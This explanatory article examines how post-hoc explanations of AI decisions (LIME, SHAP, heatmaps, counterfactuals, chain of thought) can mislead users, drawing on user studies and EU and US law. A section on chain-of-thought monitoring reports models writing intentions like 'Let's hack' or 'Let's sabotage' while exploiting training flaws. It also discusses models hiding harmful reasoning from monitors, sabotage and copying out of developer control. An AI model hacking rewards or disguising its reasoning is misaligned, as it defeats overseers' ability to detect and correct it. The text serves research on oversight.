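# Misleading AI explanations and their effects on users

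## What it means for an explanation to mislead

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced it. Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models that combine so many features of a case that nobody can tell why a model made a decision by inspecting it. Developers have therefore built methods that supply reasons separately, most of which give post-hoc explanations, produced after the decision by a second method or by the model itself. An explanation misleads when it causes someone to judge the model or its output in a way the facts do not support, whether or not anyone intended it.

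A bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year because a model trained on past loans predicts that she will default. The applicant may read an explanation of the prediction to decide whether to contest the refusal or what to change before she applies again. A loan officer, who can overrule the model, may read it too. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. An explanation can mislead people about either, so the officer may let one bad refusal stand, or the bank may keep using a bad model for years.

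*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) formally defines a misleading explanation in terms of trust in the whole model. Let O(E) be 1 if a user trusts the model after seeing explanation E, and 0 if not. Let O\*(B) be 1 if the model B deserves trust, and 0 if not. The explanation is misleading when O(E) ≠ O\*(B), meaning that the user either trusts a model that doesn't deserve it or doesn't trust one that does. The definition does not depend on the designer's intentions, which other terms distinguish. A dark pattern is a design meant to steer users against their own interest, and an explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers did not intend.

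### The forms an explanation takes

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and serves as its explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani use two-level if-then rules, in which an outer condition picks out a group of cases and inner rules give the output for that group. The bank's version might read "if the applicant rents, then refuse if income is below £35,000 and time in the job is under two years". Developers build these rules by running the complex model on many applications, recording its outputs, and searching for a short set of rules that reproduces them. The rules describe the complex model as a whole, and a bank could inspect them before using the model.

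Feature attribution scores how much each feature mattered to a single decision. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does this without access to the inside of the model. It generates variants of the applicant's file with some entries switched off, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the bank's model f in the neighbourhood π of this applicant, and Ω penalises complexity. The scores hold only in that neighbourhood, so income may dominate this refusal but hardly matter for a wealthy applicant.

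SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), also perturbs the input and measures the output, but it divides the credit differently. It starts from a base value, the average output when nothing is known about the applicant, and divides the difference between that and her actual output among her features. Suppose a hypothetical model with two features gives the average applicant a 60% chance of approval and this applicant 20%. Adding her income first lowers the estimate from 60% to 40%, and adding her short time in the job then lowers it to 20%, so each feature accounts for 20 points. In the other order, time in the job lowers it from 60% to 50%, and income lowers it the remaining 30 points. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income scores −25 and time in the job −15, which add up to the full 40-point drop.

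Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing credit among features meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. But most models cannot run with missing values, so the method fills them in with typical ones, often as if the features were independent. It can therefore query the model about people who could not exist.

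For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. If the bank's model also reads a scanned payslip, a gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would shift the output, and colours the scan to match. Unlike LIME, this method uses the model's internals, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. A patch of the payslip can have a gradient near zero even if blanking it out would reverse the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. Researchers can test that claim by erasing the supposedly important parts and checking whether the output changes.

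A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest change that would reverse the decision, although several different changes may each be enough. It is not meant to convey the model's internal logic.

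An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still be bad advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a rejected applicant who is told that a higher income would have been enough for approval and moves to a better-paid job. The move resets her length of employment, which the model also uses, so she may be rejected again. They compare counterfactual explanations like this one with the "principal reasons" that US credit law at the time required lenders to give for a refusal. In practice, lenders gave no more than four reasons, and they could list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it had counted.

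Language models write their reasons as prose. A user can ask for a justification after the model answers, or the model can write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) recounts that users could elicit reasoning text from earlier models by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models write it without that prompt. Such text is far easier to read than a column of scores, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls these self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how that process ran.

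### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. If a rule list is the surrogate for a bank's model and the two agree on 950 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 95%. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper largely because researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility.

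High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone from one district, and everyone from that district, but no one else in the bank's files, has a short credit history. The rule "refuse anyone with a short credit history" then reproduces every decision, with a fidelity of 100%, but gives the wrong cause. The applicant could spend five years building up a credit history and the model would still refuse her. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead, and correlations like this between features make that possible.

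An explanation can be faithful but implausible, or plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the model refused the applicant because she submitted her form after midnight, which happened to correlate with default in the old data. A faithful explanation would cite the submission time, which she might well mistake for a glitch even though she needs it to contest the refusal. "Income too low for the amount requested" would convince her at once, and a text generator trained on reasons written by human loan officers will readily produce that sentence whether or not income affected the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it, as when a judge reads the reasons for a prediction of reoffending.

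An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, since an explanation approximates the model and so must deviate from it somewhere. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. An explanation misleads when its deviation from the model changes someone's judgement; if every imperfect explanation counted as misleading, the term would be too broad to be useful.

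### Four kinds of misleading explanation, and what it takes to detect them

A report that users "detected" a misleading explanation could mean that they noticed the answer was wrong, that they noticed the reasons were bad, or that they realised the reasons were not how the model reached its answer. Each of these requires different knowledge, and the four kinds of misleading explanation do not all require users to notice the same thing.

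An explanation can be unfaithful by accident, as when a bank uses LIME in good faith but the scores misstate why it refused an applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's random sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook, although Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, considered it fairly robust to this noise. They also warned that no linear explanation may be faithful where the original model is highly non-linear even for cases close to the applicant's. To detect the problem, the applicant would have to realise that the stated reasons are not the model's own, and the refusal letter offers little help with that. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

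An explanation can be empty of information. A letter refusing credit that states only that the application "did not meet our lending criteria" gives a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information about the decision. The US Congress had such letters in mind when it legislated on credit refusals. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage from the legislative history that contrasts telling applicants only that they fall short of a creditor's standards with telling them, for example, that they have not lived in the area long enough. An applicant can detect an empty explanation from the text alone, by noticing that the reasons are bad, without knowing anything about the model.

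Someone at a bank may deliberately shape an explanation so that the model looks better than it is. Fairwashing, which gives an unfair model a fair-looking explanation, is one example. Detecting this means realising that the stated reasons are not the ones behind the model's decision, which is harder because someone chose them to look right. Barocas and colleagues describe a grey area in which a lender that may disclose only a few factors can choose, among the true ones, those that suit its own interests. Every stated reason is then true, so checking each one against the model would reveal nothing wrong.

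An explanation can mislead by arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. Suppose the model wrongly predicts default, and a fluent explanation with statistics and a measured tone persuades the loan officer to agree. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies the deliberate version, in which an attacker manipulates only how the explanation frames an incorrect recommendation and leaves the model, the input and the displayed answer alone. The study measures the attack's success by comparing users' trust under these explanations with their trust under benign ones. The same problem can arise without an attacker, since language models can argue fluently for their own mistakes. Even a faithful explanation can mislead in this way, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model can give a wrong answer and accurately describe the reasoning behind it. To detect the error, the officer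 needs to know about lending and about this applicant, while knowing how the model works is neither necessary nor enough.

### How studies measure the effect

Researchers can measure the effects of explanations on people in several ways, and the choice of measure often determines what they find. The simplest measure is stated trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude measured with questionnaires, from reliance, a behaviour that has to be observed, and most later work follows this distinction. A person trusts a system if she reports confidence in it, and relies on it if she acts on its output.

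In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants worked through fifteen loan-approval scenarios with each AI system and then rated their trust. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation. Ratings like these cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, and they are a weak guide to behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), stated trust correlated only weakly with how often people used the AI's explanations (r = .26). *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but still relied on it heavily, because it was available at two in the morning and a human expert was not. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found discrepancies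 between self-reports and behaviour in multiple studies.

How often users agree with an AI is a behavioural measure, but it does not show whether they accept the right advice. Suppose two loan officers review the same 100 applications, and the model is right about 80 of them. One follows the model on exactly those 80, overrules it on the other 20, and gets every case right. The other also follows it 80 times, but accepts all 20 errors and overrules 20 correct recommendations, and gets 60 right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore separate over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By contrast, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which drops self-report scales because they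 are unreliable, presents increased reliance as a benefit of certain counterfactual explanations. The same increase would be harmful if the model were bad.

Decision accuracy is closer to what a bank or an applicant cares about, and confidence can rise without it, even within a single session. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% once they also saw its explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer and rose only when they saw the explanation, so a study that asked only how people felt would have counted the explanation as a success.

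The result does not hold for every task. Cohen and colleagues found that people answering questions from the US law-school admission test were 72.5% accurate when they saw a language model's explanations and 48.5% accurate when they saw only its answers, with twenty people in each group. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its explanations found the correct answer less than half the time.

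The last measure is whether people notice an anomaly. The experimenter plants an explanation that is random or belongs to another case, and records whether anyone remarks on it. This comes closest to detection in the everyday sense, but people's decisions may not depend on whether they notice. An officer can find the reasons odd and still approve the refusal because she agrees with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)* cites evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. The officer can also overrule a wrong refusal based on the file, without having read the explanation.

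Some people argue that explanations protect users because seeing why a model made a decision helps them catch its errors, contest the decision and change the outcome. Sceptics reply that explanations given after a decision cannot provide this protection. In support, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's responses, whether correct or incorrect. Critics of explanation design attribute the harm to the choices that make an explanation persuasive, which can mislead people even when every reason given is true.

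## The view that explanations protect the people who use AI

The argument that explanations protect people relies on users having knowledge that models lack. A doctor may not know how a neural network works, but she knows which symptoms suggest flu. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses flu, with an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare these reasons with what she knows about flu and the patient, and reject the diagnosis if the reasons are poor. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a doctor with such an explanation is "much better positioned to make a decision".

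Supporters of this view also argue that explanations reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. Developers usually test a model on data they held back from training, but that data often has the same flaws as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. A model could score well by using the ID number and then fail on new patients. The predictions alone would not reveal this, but an explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction.

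One of their own examples is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of the held-back posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about religion, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the irrelevant features, did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Online workers without machine learning expertise were good at picking the second version after seeing explanations for a handful of posts, although the usual test, accuracy on held-back posts, favoured the first. Workers also improved the bad classifier by marking irrelevant words for deletion in three rounds, which took under eleven minutes in total.

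The same reasoning applies to a rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision, and to anyone who reads an AI system's reasoning text to catch it planning misconduct.

### Rejecting a bad model

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 images, selected so that every wolf appeared in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told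 the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts that had contributed most to each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier; afterwards, 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. Most students therefore ended up distrusting the classifier for the right reason. But no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look at two revealing mistakes. Snow is also easy to see and name, and 12 students had thought of it before seeing LIME's explanations.

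Later tests were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and heatmaps, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, and the others each had a fault, such as wrong labels in the training data or a reliance on the background of the photograph.

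The median rating was 4, 4 or 3 for the sound model and 2, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on the background, depending on which of three methods produced the heatmap. Most testers reported that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds.

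The heatmaps gave the testers useful information, but they made limited use of it. In a separate check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and found that the attribution methods they tried did give weight to the background. It is unclear how much the heatmaps helped, because all the reported ratings came from people who had seen one. The researchers also note that testers may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the breeds, and that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. A loan officer can't check predictions as easily as the dog testers could, since it may take years to find out whether a predicted default was right.

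Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a blinded study comparing people who knew what kind of fault to look for with people who did not. Their paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital tag in the image. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the disease. The engineer does not know the model uses the tag and has to find out from explanations.

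The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend dog-breed models for deployment. Some saw only the models' predictions. Others also saw heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a user-specified concept, such as stripes, affects the output. The table gives the median ratings. If an explanation works, people who see it should give the flawed model a low rating.

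| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, none of the explanations brought the flawed model's median rating below 3, the middle of the scale. Heatmaps and concept scores did lower it somewhat, from the 4 given by people who saw only predictions. But a tester who ends up undecided may well approve the model. People who saw influential training images gave the sound and flawed models the same median rating. Among people who had a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected the flawed model.

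Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations still help users who know what fault to look for, and Adebayo and colleagues partly agree. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age from the images. The model's heatmaps highlighted the tag when the tester used a tagged X-ray. A hospital that suspected its model of relying on tags could therefore confirm it this way, but without that suspicion it would have no reason to run the test.

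Even this narrower use has limits. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model ignored it, which could lead a user to reject a good model. That user would also have been misled under Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew it was there. In the study with people, participants who saw heatmaps gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with or without a warning.

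*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting spurious correlations the user does not know about, and it proposes a way to compare methods on that task. However, its scores rate only the explanation methods, and the 2020 study found that people can hesitate to reject a model even when the heatmaps show the fault.

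### Contesting a decision

Someone refused a loan needs to know what counted against her, but she does not need to judge the bank's model as a whole. Several laws now give people a right to such an explanation, though they differ in how accurate it must be.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) lets them request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union connected the two provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data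 "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was false, and warned that the right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect information.

The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be true, so a plausible account of a procedure that the company did not use would not meet the requirement. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. These two demands can conflict, because a short account of a complex model leaves things out, and the company decides what to omit.

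The customer also cannot easily check whether an explanation describes what the company did. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the rule produced her score. Companies may object that such material is a trade secret or contains other people's data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the ruling provides for closed proceedings where trade secrets prevent disclosure. In those cases the customer depends on an authority or a court to check the explanation.

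The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA treats a credit score as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore not apply when a bank's officers actually weigh the score against other evidence.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* reaches further because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention accuracy or give the person a way to check the explanation. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness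 count as high-risk. A bank might satisfy the wording by explaining that its loan officer relied on a credit score and the applicant's debts, without finding out what produced the score.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is uncertain. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, places the article in Chapter IX and gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, will not apply to systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. On that reading, Article 86 kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk,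 so a lender could argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This rule requires accuracy more clearly than Article 86 does, and a lender that based its stated reasons on unfaithful feature attributions could break it without knowing.

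### Catching misconduct in reasoning text

Reasoning text offers a different kind of protection, because it can reveal what a system is about to do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for using it as a safety measure in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper has more than forty contributors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It proposes an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning text and flags signs of harmful intent. A developer could then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. Another AI system, rather than the person using the model, usually reads the reasoning text.

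Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how transformers work, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a transformer passes through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through text that the model has written. A long enough chain of consecutive steps must therefore pass through the reasoning text, which serves as working memory. People can usually understand this text because current models learn from human writing. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as a model sabotaging work or copying itself out of its developer's control, to require planning long enough to need this working memory.

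On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A monitor can still catch misconduct in that text, but less reliably. Models that exploited flaws in their training or manipulated data have often written down their intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the way developers train reasoning models makes the models' reasoning more revealing than an ordinary answer. Developers reward the model for a correct final answer and mostly do not reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. An ordinary model asked to think step by step, by contrast, produces its reasoning under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

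They call the opportunity fragile because developers could lose it through ordinary design choices. More training that rewards only correct answers could make models' written reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. Even rewarding only the final answer for looking good might have some of this effect, since the same parts of the model produce the reasoning and the answer. New designs may also let models reason at length without writing anything down.

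They acknowledge that reasoning text is incomplete, citing experiments in which it leaves things out, but argue that a monitor can still be useful as one layer of protection among several. They also warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because a model could leave the harmful part of its reasoning unwritten, and a more capable model might deliberately disguise it. A follow-up, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), proposes having a language model grade how legible the text is and how much of the reasoning it covers, so developers can notice if either declines.

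Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the text to users. Users who could read it might spot problems and report them. But public exposure would also give developers legal and reputational reasons to train the model to write text that looks safe, and the text might then stop revealing misconduct.

### What the view assumes

Explanations can protect people in these ways only if they are faithful, someone can catch falsified ones, and readers draw the right conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues accept part of this, since they make their case conditional on explanations being "faithful and intelligible". If LIME had highlighted the animals when the classifier was using the snow, the students would have had good reason to trust a bad model.

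The possibility that an explanation could be false matters most when whoever supplies it benefits from the decision, as a lender defending a refusal does. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would have had little reason to question it.

Even a faithful explanation protects people only if the reader acts on it correctly. For example, a doctor who sees that a model relied on a hospital tag must recognise that the tag is irrelevant to the disease and be willing to overrule a diagnosis that otherwise looks right.

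## The view that after-the-fact explanations cannot be relied on

Sceptics doubt that an explanation produced after a decision can be faithful enough to rely on when a loan or a prison term is at stake. Some of their arguments follow from definitions and would hold for any model. Others depend on how particular models behave, the explainer's incentives, or how many questions an applicant can ask.

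### A perfect copy would make the model unnecessary

The best-known argument comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. By "explanation" she means a surrogate model, which is built to imitate the original, and she concludes that such explanations "must be wrong". If a list of rules gave the same output as a bank's model for every possible applicant, the bank could discard the model and decide by the rules. A surrogate that cannot replace the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. If fidelity is 90%, it differs in one case in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

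This argument is purely logical and doesn't show that the surrogate is wrong about any particular applicant. The bank can check by running both models on an applicant's file. If both refuse the applicant, the surrogate at least has the right output.

An explanation that matches a model's predictions may still give the wrong reason for them, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions by predicting arrest for people who are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and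 concluded that COMPAS did too. If she is right, the explanation made COMPAS look worse than it was. This second argument holds only if the data contain closely correlated features.

Neither argument rules out explanations that make a narrower claim. For example, a bank can confirm that a counterfactual explanation is true by running the altered file through its model. Rudin objects that narrow explanations leave out too much. She shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map shows which parts of the picture mattered but not how the model used them.

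Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. Rudin also disputes that simple models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data.

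Simple models are good enough in some fields but not in others. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses may require a black box, although she had not encountered such a case. Babic and Cohen (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, concede that an interpretable model may be less accurate, but they would rather face that trade-off openly than accept the "fool's gold" of after-the-fact explanations. The trade-off hardly arises for language models, because no short list of rules can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. Interpretable models don't always help their users either. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

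### When the explainer has a decision to defend

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations are useful in cooperative situations but pointless or harmful in adversarial ones. A situation is cooperative when the parties want the same thing, as when a company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work. It is adversarial when their interests conflict, as when a bank must explain a refusal to an applicant who may use the explanation to challenge the bank. They argue that the bank can choose among many plausible explanations and has no incentive to choose a revealing one.

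The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, which are the people the method compares the applicant with. A hypothetical model shows how much the reference data can matter. It starts every applicant at a 50% chance of approval, adds one percentage point for each £1,000 of income above £30,000, and subtracts 20 points for living in a certain district. The applicant earns £30,000 and lives in that district, so she scores 30%. Suppose that a tenth of applicants live in the district and that the average income is £40,000 both inside and outside it.

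If the bank compares her with all applicants, SHAP gives her income −10 points and her district −18. If it compares her only with applicants from her own district, her income still gets −10 but her district gets 0, because everyone in the comparison lives there. Both calculations are correct, but the second explanation doesn't show that her address counted against her. Lundberg and Lee's proof that there is only one fair way to divide the credit doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the comparison group.

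The choice of model gives the bank similar freedom. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP explained the two models differently even in a case where they agreed. A bank choosing between two equally accurate models is therefore also choosing its explanations. The bank has even more choice with counterfactual explanations. For a standard dataset of German loan applicants and a common type of black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each person.

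Bordt and colleagues conclude that no ground truth makes one explanation more correct than another. This is right about shares of credit, since no fact about the hypothetical model settles whether the district deserves −18 or 0. But there are facts about how the model would score a different file. Moving the applicant to another district would raise her score by 20 points whatever comparison group the bank picked, and an explanation that leads her to think otherwise is misleading. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model on files she chooses should test it directly and ignore the bank's explanations. Later sections discuss this approach in connection with audits.

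Krishna and colleagues measured how far explanation methods disagree in practice. One of their six measures, feature agreement, takes the k most important features according to each of two methods and calculates the share they have in common:

feature agreement = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k

If one method lists income, district and time in the job, and another lists income, age and credit history, they share one feature out of three, so agreement is 1/3. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or to push the decision in the same direction.

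They applied six popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels hardly agreed (0.001).

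Disagreement between the methods shows that a bank could often get a different explanation by switching methods, and the argument about adversarial contexts depends on this. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things.

Even people with no reason to deceive anyone lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, two suggested measuring something such as fidelity, seven used a personal rule of thumb, and five had no way to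 resolve the conflict. The last two groups, 12 people in total, make up the paper's headline figure of 86% who relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce some confusion for developers, but two methods can agree and both misrepresent how a model reached its decision. It would also give a lender another setting it could adjust to influence how its model's decisions are explained.

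A determined decision-maker may not need an explanation method to justify a decision. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, used records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by COMPAS. They simulated an official who defends each decision with a statement about past defendants, such as that people with a certain charge and number of earlier convictions were significantly more likely to reoffend than defendants overall. The statement could mention at most two features, could not mention race, sex or age, and had to pass a significance test on public records. For 68% of the 1,235 test cases, the official could find one such statement to support "high risk" and another to support "low risk". Such statements could also justify 88% of the decisions made by a system that ranked defendants by race alone.

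The result is narrower than the title suggests. It comes from one dataset, and the simulated official searches many groups and reports one that passes the test, without correcting for the number of attempts. A stricter test would lower the 68% but probably wouldn't eliminate the problem, since a defendant can belong to one group that reoffends often and another that seldom does. The statements also describe past defendants and not the model, which the person who receives one cannot tell. US lenders who refuse credit must state the factors they actually considered, and a similar rule here would forbid these statements.

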